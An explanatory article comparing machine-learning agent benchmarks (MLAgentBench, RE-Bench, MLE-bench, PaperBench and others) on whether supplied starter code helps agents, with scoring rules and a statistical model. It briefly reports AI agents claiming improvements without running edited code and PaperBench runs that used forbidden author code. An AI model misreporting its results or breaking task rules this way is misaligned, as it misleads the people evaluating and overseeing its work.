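# Are AI agents better at improving supplied machine-learning code than at building ML systems from scratch?

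## What does each kind of benchmark give the agent?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. ML research is largely programming. A researcher writes code that trains a model, runs it, reads the results, changes something and runs it again. Since 2023, several groups have built benchmarks that test how well AI systems can do this work without human help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can use it to compare AI systems with each other or with people.

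These benchmarks fall roughly into two kinds. In one, the agent starts with a working program and has to improve it, usually by making it more accurate and sometimes by making it faster. In the other, it starts with a description of a problem, a dataset or a research paper, and has to write the program itself. Among four of the best-known suites, MLAgentBench and RE-Bench supply code, while MLE-bench and PaperBench do not. The four also differ widely in how long the tasks are, what the agent can find out while it works, and who or what grades the result. Because of these other differences, comparing scores between the two kinds doesn't establish that agents edit ML code well and build it badly, though people often draw that conclusion and it could be true.

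### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To do research, it needs a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is a program that runs commands, edits files and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold includes the prompts, the tools, any memory, and any procedure for searching among possible solutions. An agent is the model and the scaffold together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses "agent" in the same way.

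Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, built a fairly simple scaffold. At every step it sends the model a list of tools, the task, general advice about experiments, and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with a reflection on the last result, an updated plan, a "fact check" that separates what a run has confirmed from what is still a guess, and one action in a fixed format, such as executing a script. The environment carries out the action, and the output goes into the next prompt. Some actions involve further model calls. When the agent edits a script, for instance, it writes an instruction in English, and another language model rewrites the file. The fact check is there because early versions of the agent would edit a file and then report an improvement without running it.

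Other scaffolds work differently. AIDE, built for data-science competitions, runs a tree search over complete solutions. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found in *MLE-bench* that AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out, while two general-purpose scaffolds sometimes stopped after a few minutes. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FML-bench* that agents usually come with their own code editor and tools for running experiments, which makes it hard to tell what causes a difference in scores.

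### Starter code and from-scratch tasks

Starter code is code that the agent receives at the start of a task and that already runs, or nearly runs, and produces a scorable result. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a suite made from ML research competitions, provides a typical package: a simple baseline model, a Python environment with the necessary libraries, scripts for training, inference and evaluation, and data split into training, development and test sets.

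This package gives the agent much more than a baseline model. The agent can measure whether a change helped, because the evaluation script is already there. The package also shows what the output should look like. If an agent does well with it, the evaluation script may have helped more than the baseline model did.

Benchmarks that ask agents to improve supplied code also differ in how much of that code the agent may change. In MLRC-Bench the agent can edit only the directory that holds the method, and the evaluation scripts are read-only. FML-bench, from Zou and colleagues, has 18 tasks built on existing research codebases, and each task comes with a list of editable files. In MLAgentBench the agent can rework the whole pipeline, from data processing to the training loop.

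In a from-scratch task, the agent receives a description, data or a paper, but no code that solves the task. AIRS-Bench, which Protopopov, Raileanu and colleagues (2026) assembled from 20 problems in recent ML papers, is a current example. The agent does not have to write its own neural-network library. MLE-bench provides useful Python packages, and PaperBench lets the agent browse the internet.

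### MLAgentBench

MLAgentBench is the oldest of the four suites. Huang and colleagues described 15 tasks in 2023, but the published version, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), has 13. The two dropped were probably those in which the agent wrote small research tools, since they had no numerical score. The tasks range from standard exercises, such as classifying images or the sentiment of film reviews, to problems that researchers were still working on, such as training a language model on only about ten million words. In two tasks, the agent has to make code faster instead of improving predictions. Each task's folder in the *MLAgentBench* code repository has one part with the files the agent sees at the start and another, hidden from the agent, with the scripts that prepare the data and grade the result.

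The clearest example is the task on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The agent's directory contains a 106-line training script, a data folder and a backup folder. The agent is told to improve the model's performance by more than 10%, train for at most ten epochs (passes through the training data), and save the predictions for the test images in submission.csv. The supplied script defines a small network with two convolutional layers, trains it, prints its accuracy and saves the predictions.

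Huang and colleagues describe one run on this task by an agent using Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. The agent read the script and ran it unchanged, getting a test accuracy of 52.53%. It then tripled the learning rate, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Next it added dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, and got 49.34%. Then it widened the convolutional layers and got 64.31%, which was high enough to count as a success.

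Two of the three ideas in that run were bad, but they did no harm because the script printed accuracy on the test images after every epoch. The agent could see almost at once that a change had failed and go back to the original file. This accuracy was also almost the same measure that would determine the agent's grade.

A printed number helps only if the agent knows how to interpret it. While developing the benchmark, Huang and colleagues saw an agent on a Parkinson's disease task raise an error measure from 61.40 to 76.16 and record this as progress. The task description did not specify that lower was better.

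The benchmark limited each run mainly by the number of actions. In the 2023 experiments, an agent could take 50 actions with Claude-1 and 30 with GPT-4, whose calls cost more. The designers chose tasks on which experiments run quickly and cheaply.

Huang and colleagues report in an appendix, though, that the code MLAgentBench supplies does not run by itself on four of the original 15 tasks. Two are beginners' competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, where the agent has to work out which features of the data to use and then write and train a model. The third is the film-review task, where the agent has to write the model by fine-tuning an existing language model called BERT. The fourth is a newer Kaggle contest on identifying sea animals in images. Because these tasks have no baseline model, Huang and colleagues compare the agent's result with a trivial guess,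 such as 50% accuracy on the film reviews.

Chan and colleagues write that MLAgentBench provides a simple baseline solution for each task, but these four tasks don't have one. They fall between improving supplied code and building from scratch, because the agent gets a file but has to do all the modelling itself. The MLAgentBench average therefore includes some building as well as improvements to working code.

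### RE-Bench

RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. It has only seven tasks, all open-ended research engineering problems that its designers wrote by hand. The agent starts with a working solution and improves it as far as it can. On most tasks, it can call a scoring function as it works to check its score.

The RE-Bench tasks are also long. Kwa and colleagues, who used RE-Bench in a larger study of how long a task AI agents can complete, rate all seven at eight hours of work for a skilled person. The tasks have no fixed endpoint, so they are scored on a continuous scale. To classify runs as successes or failures, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that makes a quick, modest gain over the starting solution would therefore fail, although a similar gain might well pass on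 MLAgentBench.

### MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started with 5,673 completed competitions, removed those organised by Kaggle's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept competitions that resembled current ML engineering and whose grading they could reproduce.

The agent gets the competition's description, its dataset and some general Python packages, but no solution. It must submit a CSV file (a plain-text table) of predictions for the test set. It may choose its own method, but a trained model must make the predictions. The agent may not fill in answers from its own knowledge or look up solutions online. Chan and colleagues compared the agents' code with 50 public notebooks from each competition and disqualified anything more than 60% similar.

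During an MLE-bench run, the agent can send its file to a checker as often as it likes. The checker reports whether the file is valid, with an error message if it is not, but gives no score. Human competitors on Kaggle could often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. To find out how good its model is, the agent has to set aside part of the training data and write its own evaluation. This is ordinary practice in data science, but it is another step the agent can get wrong, and the supplied script in the CIFAR-10 task already did it.

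The file format was also an obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that all the agents often failed to produce a valid submission, and that they did not always use the checker even though their prompts encouraged it. Huang and colleagues had supplied starter code to ensure that the agent could make a proper submission. A low score on MLE-bench can therefore result from a badly formatted table as well as a poor model.

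In the standard setup, the agent has up to 24 hours per attempt on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10, a mid-range graphics processor (GPU) for data centres.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for special presentation. The agent receives a paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify vague points in the text. It must then write a complete code repository that reproduces the paper's experiments, including a script called reproduce.sh that runs everything.

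The agent may browse the internet, but it may not use the authors' code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of all 646 runs for forbidden web addresses. They found ten runs in which the agent had used such material and gave those runs a score of zero.

After the agent finishes, the graders copy its repository to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there, so that the agent cannot get credit for results it merely typed in. In the first experiments the script could run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average. A language model then decides whether the submission meets each point in a rubric, a detailed checklist that Starace and colleagues wrote with an author of each paper. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 points in total. The agent never sees the rubric and has to infer from the paper what matters.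 The benchmark's rules do not limit the agent's time or computing power.

MLE-bench and PaperBench are both from-scratch benchmarks, but they give the agent different work. MLE-bench uses Kaggle competitions, which leave the method open and score a simple model as highly as a clever one if it predicts as well. In PaperBench, someone else has already chosen the method. The agent gets no credit for a better idea of its own and has to implement the chosen method faithfully, including the comparisons and the less interesting experiments.

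### The four suites side by side

| | MLAgentBench | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 13 (15 in the 2023 version), from standard datasets, Kaggle and current research | 7 handwritten research engineering problems | 75 Kaggle competitions | 20 papers from ICML 2024 |
| What the agent starts with | Description, data and a training script, which does not run on four of the original tasks | A working solution | Description and data | The paper and an addendum |
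| What it hands in | Usually a file of predictions; on some tasks a trained model or faster code | An improved solution | A file of predictions | A code repository with a script that runs all the experiments |
| Feedback during the run | Whatever the scripts print, which on CIFAR-10 includes test accuracy | A scoring function on most tasks | A validity check without a score | None from the graders; the agent can compare its results with the paper's |
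| Human work per task | No common estimate; experiments are short | 8 hours | Under 2 hours for 22 tasks, 2 to 10 for 38, over 10 for 15 | Several days at least |
| Limits and hardware | 30 or 50 actions in the 2023 runs, on a computing cluster | Tasks sized for an eight-hour human attempt | 24 hours, one A10 GPU | No limit in the rules; grading rerun on one A10 GPU |
| Grader | A script, mostly by comparison with the baseline | An automatic score | A script, by comparison with Kaggle's human competitors | A language model with a hidden rubric |

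The estimates of human work measure different things. Kwa and colleagues timed people doing the RE-Bench tasks. The MLE-bench figures are engineers' guesses at how long an experienced colleague would need to produce a sensible solution, which is well short of a medal, excluding model training time. Still, the gaps between the benchmarks are large enough that they would remain even with some error in the estimates. RE-Bench tasks look closer in length to a mid-range Kaggle competition than to the CIFAR-10 exercise, although, like that exercise, they give the agent code. PaperBench tasks take longer than any of these.

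The two benchmarks also share a source of tasks. All of the MLE-bench tasks and six of the 15 original MLAgentBench tasks came from Kaggle. Three of those six are among the four MLAgentBench tasks without running code.

If an agent does well on MLAgentBench and poorly on PaperBench, the supplied training script is only one possible reason. MLAgentBench also gives the agent a much smaller job, lets it check its accuracy after each change, and uses a script to grade it on one number, whereas PaperBench uses a language model to grade it on hundreds of points. We want to know the starter-code effect, which is the change in an agent's success on one task when someone supplies working code and holds everything else fixed, including the agent's budget (the time, computing power, tokens or number of attempts it may use). No comparison between two of these suites can isolate that effect. The closest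 comparison is within MLAgentBench, where the same agent works under the same limit on actions both with and without a running baseline, but on different problems.

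## What did the four benchmarks report, and can the scores be compared?

Three of the four benchmarks launched with a headline percentage for the best agent: 37.5% on MLAgentBench, 16.9% on MLE-bench and 21.0% on PaperBench. The highest score is from the benchmark that supplies code, but the three percentages measure different things. An agent succeeds on MLAgentBench by beating a simple script by a modest margin. On MLE-bench it has to place near the top among human competitors, and on PaperBench it earns partial credit on a long checklist.

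### The launch results

Huang and colleagues used MLAgentBench to test seven language models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three versions of Claude. Claude 3 Opus did best, with an average success rate of 37.5%.

The success rates behind that average ranged from 100% on older, well-known datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle contests, some of which may have opened after the model's training. The model had probably seen many solutions to the old problems, and the recent contests may be harder. At least one of the newer contests also has no running script, which could contribute to the difference. A 20-point gap between the averages of two suites is small compared with this range within one suite.

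In Chan and colleagues' tests on MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning a medal in 16.9% of attempts with the AIDE scaffold. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%. More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. Chan and colleagues note that the agents could often use newer techniques than the people who entered the original competitions.

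Starace and colleagues ran six models on PaperBench, three times per paper, for up to 12 hours each time. In the main setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% and o1 averaged 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less.

RE-Bench results have appeared in several forms. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, given eight hours per task, did about as well as a human expert at the 24th percentile, and about as well as Claude 3 Opus. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's public run logs, instead lists pass rates of 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version), 1% for o1-preview, and 0% for both DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Opus.

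These figures are consistent, because the pass mark is the average human score and an agent at the 24th percentile normally scores below it. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as some of the human experts, but someone who saw only the pass rate would think it had achieved nothing.

Scores on RE-Bench and MLE-bench have since risen substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 passes in 97% of the RE-Bench runs that Stanford AIMS Lab lists. In March 2026, Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* page listed the MLE-bench record as a 77.78% medal rate, and 90.91% on the 22 simplest competitions. The record holder, Disarray, combines four models from three companies. The launch scores on MLAgentBench and PaperBench come from models that are now at least about two years old, so they don't show how current agents would score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,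 November 2026) describes these research skills as getting harder to measure.

### How each benchmark turns a result into a score

**MLAgentBench.** The benchmark's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, defines the success rate as the percentage of runs that end more than 10% better than the starter code. Taking "10%" in its usual relative sense, and writing *r* for the agent's result and *b* for the average result of the supplied script, a run succeeds if

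$$\frac{r-b}{b} > 0.10$$

On tasks where lower numbers are better, the numerator becomes *b* − *r*. Only the result at the last step counts, so an agent that finds a good version and then makes it worse has failed.

Improvement as a percentage of the baseline is hard to compare across tasks because the maximum possible improvement varies. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) uses the same fraction as a continuous score on 48 tasks, each of which starts from the code of a published paper. In one task, on wireless sensing, the published accuracy is 93.94%. Even a perfect classifier would improve on that by only 6.5%, so no one could succeed at the task under MLAgentBench's rule. In another, the published model predicts a property of molecules with an average error of 0.065, which could be reduced by up to 100%.

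The percentage improvement also depends on whether the benchmark measures accuracy or errors. Going from 90% to 92% accuracy raises accuracy by 2.2% but cuts errors by 20%.

**RE-Bench.** Here the score measures how far the agent has moved from the starting solution towards a reference solution, which a human expert wrote and the agent does not see. If *c* is the reference solution's result,

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{r-b}{c-b}$$

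The starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. On some tasks, the result *r* is a logarithm. Kwa and colleagues list two tasks in which the agent has to make a program faster, and both use the logarithm of the running time, so cutting the time from eight minutes to four raises the score as much as cutting it from four to two.

This removes the problem with units, but the score now depends on who wrote the reference solution and how good it is. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in which agents improve a starting design, uses the same formula and limits scores to between 0 and 1. Some of its upper anchors come from models of what is attainable, and others are targets that the task authors set. *OWE-Bench* warns that normalised scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly and are not percentages of human ability. In *MLRC-Bench*, the upper anchor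 is the top human entry in a research competition, and the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap. A score of 0.093 on RE-Bench would mean something different because RE-Bench uses a different reference.

Researchers also differ in how they combine attempts into a score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, and the agent had 16 two-hour attempts. On four of the five tasks, the score is the best attempt's result, which is never lower than the average. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others.

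**MLE-bench.** A submission wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. With *m* for the result of the last human entry to earn bronze, the condition is simply

$$r \ge m$$

Where lower scores are better, the agent's result must be at or below the threshold (*r* ≤ *m*). Kaggle's bronze threshold depends on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams enter, the top 100 teams when 250 to 999 enter, and the top 10% when 1,000 or more enter. An agent may therefore have to beat 60% of the field in one competition and 90% in another.

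The medal rate is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Chan and colleagues meant it to be demanding. By their count, only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The comparison with people is approximate because Kaggle often keeps its test data private, and in those cases Chan and colleagues had to build new test sets from the public training data.

**PaperBench.** The rubric for each paper is a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, below it are the main contributions, and below those are increasingly specific requirements. Each requirement at the bottom scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. Every point higher up then gets the weighted average of the points directly beneath it:

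$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the *S*ᵢ are the scores beneath and the *w*ᵢ are their weights. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 2 and 1. An agent that scores 50% on the first and nothing on the second gets (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 33%. The number at the top of the tree is the replication score.

The lowest-level requirements are of three types, which test whether the code correctly implements a step, whether that step ran, and whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues included the first two types to reward partial progress. An agent can therefore get a fair score without reproducing any results, so an average of 21.0% does not mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers.

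The score depends heavily on the mix of requirements. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark in which the agent only has to write the code and the judge grades only that. o1 scored 43.4% on this version, against 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. The top of the scale is also unclear, because Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original papers' code to reach 100%, as it is often incomplete or has bugs.

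### One result under three rules

An invented example shows how much the scoring rules matter. Suppose the supplied script for an image classification task has an accuracy of 60%, a human expert's reference solution reaches 90%, and a bronze medal requires 88%. An agent raises the script's accuracy to 66.1%, just above the 66% needed for a 10% improvement.

| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
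| MLAgentBench | (66.1 − 60) / 60 = 10.2% | Success |
| RE-Bench | (66.1 − 60) / (90 − 60) | 0.20 |
| MLE-bench | 66.1 is below 88 | No medal |

If every task in a suite went like this, the same work would give the agent a success rate of 100% under the first rule, an average score of 0.20 under the second and a medal rate of zero under the third.

If the benchmark's designers had written a slightly better script, with an accuracy of 62%, and the agent had again ended at 66.1%, the improvement would be only 6.6%. That would count as a failure on MLAgentBench, and the normalised score would drop to 0.15. The medal result would not change, because the medal rule ignores the starting point. Scores on benchmarks that supply code therefore depend partly on how weak that code is.

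PaperBench can't score this example because it grades agents on replicating a paper. If a paper reported that its method reached 66% on this dataset, an agent that implemented the method correctly and got 66% could earn full marks, while a better classifier built another way could earn very little.

In the launch data, Chan and colleagues recorded how often each agent beat the median human entry and how often it won a medal. The same o1-preview submissions scored 29.4% on the first measure and 16.9% on the second.

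A pass mark also hides how far above or below it each run scored. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, which is made from programming contests, the contest score separates the ten best agents, but they all tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. Hu recommends graded credit because agents would eventually tie at a higher pass mark too. RE-Bench pass rates have reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 97% rate shows that nearly every run beat the average person's eight-hour score, but not by how much.

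### What a working script guarantees

Starter code also sets a minimum for the agent's result. An agent that only runs the supplied CIFAR-10 script gets a valid file of predictions, about half of them correct, whereas an agent that stops early on MLE-bench may have nothing to submit.

Agents often failed to submit a valid file. In the AIDE scaffold, GPT-4o submitted a file in 70.7% of attempts and a valid one in only 54.9%, while o1-preview submitted a file in 98.4% and a valid one in 82.8%. Badly formatted tables were one cause. Chan and colleagues also saw agents run commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early. An agent that starts with a script that already works on the machine can return to it if its own changes fail.

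We can roughly estimate how much agents would benefit from a supplied script that guaranteed a valid submission. Among valid submissions, o1-preview won medals 20.4% of the time (16.9 divided by 82.8) and GPT-4o 15.8% of the time (8.7 divided by 54.9). If a script had made every failed attempt valid, and these had won medals at the same rates, o1-preview's overall medal rate would have risen by 3.5 percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 7. These estimates are probably too high, because agents are more likely to fail on difficult competitions, where medals are rarer. On the other hand, an agent with a working script could also spend the time it saved on improving its model.

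The floor could have nearly doubled GPT-4o's low medal rate, but it could explain only a small part of the gap between o1-preview's 16.9% and a high score. Most of o1-preview's valid submissions weren't good enough for a medal.

Starter code does not earn points directly. If left unchanged, it fails MLAgentBench's 10% test and has a normalised score of 0 on RE-Bench. On DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues raise all negative scores to zero, so an agent that breaks the code gets the same score as one that leaves it alone.

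### Separating the difficulty of a task from the help that code gives

To find out whether starter code makes agents more successful, we need a way to describe what else affects success. A simple statistical model does this with three terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d + g\,s$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The agent's ability is *a*, and the task's difficulty is *d*. The variable *s* is 1 if the task comes with working code and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the starter-code effect.

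The model uses the logarithm of the odds because the same effect changes a success rate less when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Suppose starter code raises the log-odds of success by 1. An agent whose ability is 1 below the task's difficulty then succeeds 27% of the time without the code and 50% of the time with it. If the agent's ability is 3 above the difficulty, its success rate rises only from 95% to 98%. When scores are very high or very low, a small difference in percentage points can therefore reflect a large effect.

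Test designers use item response theory to separate the difficulty of exam questions from the ability of students. Kwa and colleagues adapted a model of this kind for AI agents. They set a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimated only the agent's ability and how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer, with no term for whether the task supplied code.

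Both *a* and *d* cover more than their names suggest. The ability *a* is that of the whole agent, including its scaffold and budget. On DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5's success rate rose from 9.4% to 49.0%, or by 2.2 in log-odds, when Moukpe and colleagues changed the scaffold and gave the model fewer but longer attempts. The launch scores of MLAgentBench (37.5%) and MLE-bench (16.9%) differ by only 1.1 in log-odds, and they come from different models in different scaffolds.

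A task's difficulty in the model depends partly on the pass mark. In the invented example, the same result passed under the 10% rule and failed under the medal rule, so the model would assign the task a lower difficulty on MLAgentBench. The model does not apply directly to PaperBench, because an average replication score is not a probability of success. Researchers would have to choose a pass mark for each paper or apply the model to the individual requirements in the rubrics.

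A more serious problem appears when every task in a suite comes with code. Imagine that an agent with an ability of 0 succeeds at half the tasks in such a suite. The log-odds are then 0, which the model can explain in any number of ways:

- The difficulty is 0 and so is the starter-code effect. The code makes no difference.
- The difficulty is 2 and the starter-code effect is 2. Without the code, the agent would succeed only 12% of the time.
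- The difficulty is −1 and the starter-code effect is −1. The code gets in the way, and the agent would succeed 73% of the time without it.

All of these fit the data perfectly, because the data determine only the difference *d* − *g*. Statisticians say the model does not identify the two terms. Running more agents on the suite or adding more tasks with code doesn't help, because every new result contains the same difference. Running the same agents on a second suite without starter code puts their abilities on a common scale and measures the second suite's difficulty, but it doesn't measure how difficult the first suite's tasks would have been without their code.

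MLAgentBench includes both kinds of task, but comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of supplied code, because the tasks without a running script differ from the rest in other ways.

Human working time could provide a helpful independent measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across the tasks they studied. But they also found that tasks of the same length can differ widely in how hard they are for models, and RE-Bench has only seven tasks over which to average out those differences. The people who attempted the RE-Bench tasks also had the starting code, so the eight hours are the time they had to improve it, and the estimate of difficulty already includes any help the code gave them. A starter-code effect calculated from these times would therefore show how much more the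 code helps agents than it helps people, rather than the full effect of the code on agents.

Another solution is to decide at random which tasks come with code, so that the two groups are about equally difficult on average. This would require many tasks, because they vary so much.

The most direct way to measure the starter-code effect is to give the same agent the same task with and without the code, keeping the budget and pass mark the same. The agent's ability and the task's difficulty then cancel out. If the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts without the code and 50% with it, the log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0, so the effect on that task is 0.85. Repeating this on many tasks would also show whether a single value of *g* is realistic, since working code could help a lot where the submission format is awkward but hurt where it leads the agent to keep refining a poor method.

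## Do the same agents do better where code is supplied?

Researchers more often run the same agents on two different suites, only one of which supplies code, than on the same task with and without code. The suites also differ in their tasks and scoring, so these results can't isolate the effect of supplying code. They can still show whether one agent's lead over another is larger or smaller on the suite that supplies it.

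### What a change in the lead means

Take two agents, A and B, and let the starter-code effect *g* in the statistical model differ between them. On a suite without code, A's lead in log-odds is

$$L_0 = a_A - a_B$$

Both agents face the same tasks, so the difficulty cancels. On a suite with code, the lead is

$$L_1 = (a_A - a_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves *g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ, which is how much more the code helps A than B. The average effect cancels out, so the lead stays the same whether the code helps both agents by the same large amount or helps neither.

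The early results show how easily this calculation misleads. On RE-Bench, the pass rates of 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1% for o1-preview give Claude a lead of about 2.3 in log-odds. On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues found the opposite order, with o1-preview ahead by about 0.9. Taken literally, these figures mean that starter code helped Claude by 3.2 log-odds more than it helped o1-preview, a huge difference that probably isn't real. The calculation assumes that each agent has a single ability that applies to both suites, but o1-preview may be better at data science than at research engineering. The scaffolds and the versions of Claude also differed between the suites.

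The PaperBench results are another reason for doubt, because they show that the ranking of two agents can change for reasons unrelated to starter code. PaperBench supplies no code, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 in the main setup and o1 surpassed that score with a different scaffold. We therefore need to know how much one agent's lead over another normally varies between benchmarks that supply no code.

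### A lead that reverses without any starter code

*EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares a scaffold for scientific work, also called EvoMaster, with three general-purpose agents, including OpenAI's Codex. The comparison is unusually well controlled because all four used the same model, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, with the same time limits and scoring scripts.

| Suite | OpenHands | OpenClaw | Codex | EvoMaster |
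|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, code-only version | 39.71% | 33.78% | 49.07% | 74.40% |
| MLE-Bench Lite (the 22 simplest competitions) | 40.91% | 18.18% | 40.91% | 75.76% |
| PostTrainBench | 12.65% | 11.95% | 15.92% | 13.83% |

EvoMaster leads Codex by 25 points on PaperBench and 35 on MLE-Bench Lite, but trails it by 2 on PostTrainBench. If PostTrainBench supplied starter code, these results would look like evidence that EvoMaster is good at building systems from scratch and Codex at editing supplied code.

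*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides no starter code, training data or training settings. It gives the agent a small language model that has only learned to continue text, and asks it to raise the model's score on a particular test, such as school arithmetic or writing Python functions. The agent has ten hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, and can use the internet.

The agent does start with some code, though. In a sample run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the model Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It first ran two supplied scripts, one that showed the time left and one that scored the model, which got 0% on 20 problems. The agent then found a dataset online and wrote its own training program. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file,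 and the model then scored 28.7%. A final run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

PostTrainBench doesn't supply a program, but it does provide, as starter code usually does, a way to measure progress and a result to fall back on. The untouched models already average 7.5%, and several of the weaker agents finished at about that level. PostTrainBench and MLE-bench are both from-scratch suites, but PostTrainBench is closer to MLAgentBench.

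This might explain part of the reversal. EvoMaster's procedure for paper replication includes planning, checking the repository for gaps and repairing them, steps that should matter less when the agent has to write only one training program. Zhu and colleagues also point to the short time allowed for training, in which EvoMaster made only modest gains on science and mathematics questions. EvoMaster's model calls cost 77.3% less than Codex's on PostTrainBench, whereas on MLE-Bench Lite and PaperBench it spent several dollars more per task than its strongest rival.

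The reversal may be noise. Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex three times, at a higher reasoning effort, and its average score varied with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is larger than the 2.09-point gap. But EvoMaster's large lead clearly disappeared, and a difference in starter code can't be the reason. A similar change between MLE-bench and a suite with supplied code would probably come partly from the choice of suite.

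### Training a model on from-scratch tasks

Another way to use two suites is to change the model and keep the scaffold. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to do ML engineering. They first trained it to imitate successful runs by stronger models, mostly on old Kaggle competitions. They then used reinforcement learning on such tasks, with rewards based on the medal thresholds. They removed competitions that also appear in MLE-bench.

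On MLE-Bench Lite, the training raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%, averaged over three evaluations. Du and colleagues also tested the model before and after training on 12 tasks from the Lite set of *MLS-Bench* (2026), a suite that supplies a research codebase with baseline methods and lets the agent change one component. The average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model did better on ten tasks, tied on one and did worse on one.

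The gain of 35 percentage points in building and the gain of 0.10 in editing are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that practice at building helps more with building than with editing. A model could move from just below bronze to just above it on a third of the competitions without much improvement in its predictions.

The individual MLS-Bench results are more informative. Four tasks account for about 87% of the total gain:

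| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal relationships in discrete data | 0.000 | 0.371 |
| Learning to act by reinforcement learning | 0.142 | 0.425 |
| Choosing the order in which a language model fills in hidden words | 0.148 | 0.387 |
| Optimising several objectives at once | 0.161 | 0.350 |

On the seven tasks where the original model scored 0.36 or more, the average gain was only about 0.02. (Both versions scored zero on the remaining task, 3D scene reconstruction.) The training seems to have helped mainly where the original model did badly, and to have done little to improve decent solutions.

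Some of those low scores may reflect broken editing rules rather than poor ideas. On MLS-Bench, an agent scores zero if it changes anything outside the lines it is allowed to edit, however good its method. A model that has learned to run its code, check the result and keep a valid candidate would gain a lot on such tasks, just as it would on MLE-bench. When supplied code comes with strict editing rules, it prevents fewer failures than one might expect.

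In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained "critic" models to read a description of the current solution and a proposed change, and predict whether the change would improve the score, leave it the same or make it worse. Their best critic was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. Even a strong model can therefore be poor at predicting which edits are worth trying.

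Bai and colleagues then used the critics in a search program in which Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and wrote the changes. At each step, the model suggested 16 ideas, and the program tested only the one the critic rated highest. With the number of tests fixed at 30 per task, the average MLS-Bench-Lite score rose from 38.77 to 41.51 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 20 tasks they had kept out of the critic's training, it rose from 30.44 to 34.24.

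These gains are all on supplied code, so they don't show whether a critic would help more or less on a from-scratch suite. But the training data came from both kinds of task. MLS-Bench already had baseline programs. The Kaggle-style tasks had none, so Bai and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a basic solution that ran. They then treated both kinds of task identically, and in a setup like this, a from-scratch task becomes an editing task once the first program works.

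The two MLS-Bench experiments also produced different results on one reinforcement-learning task. Du and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.142, while every version of Bai and colleagues' system scored zero, even though it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both experiments supplied the same code but used different scaffolds and budgets.

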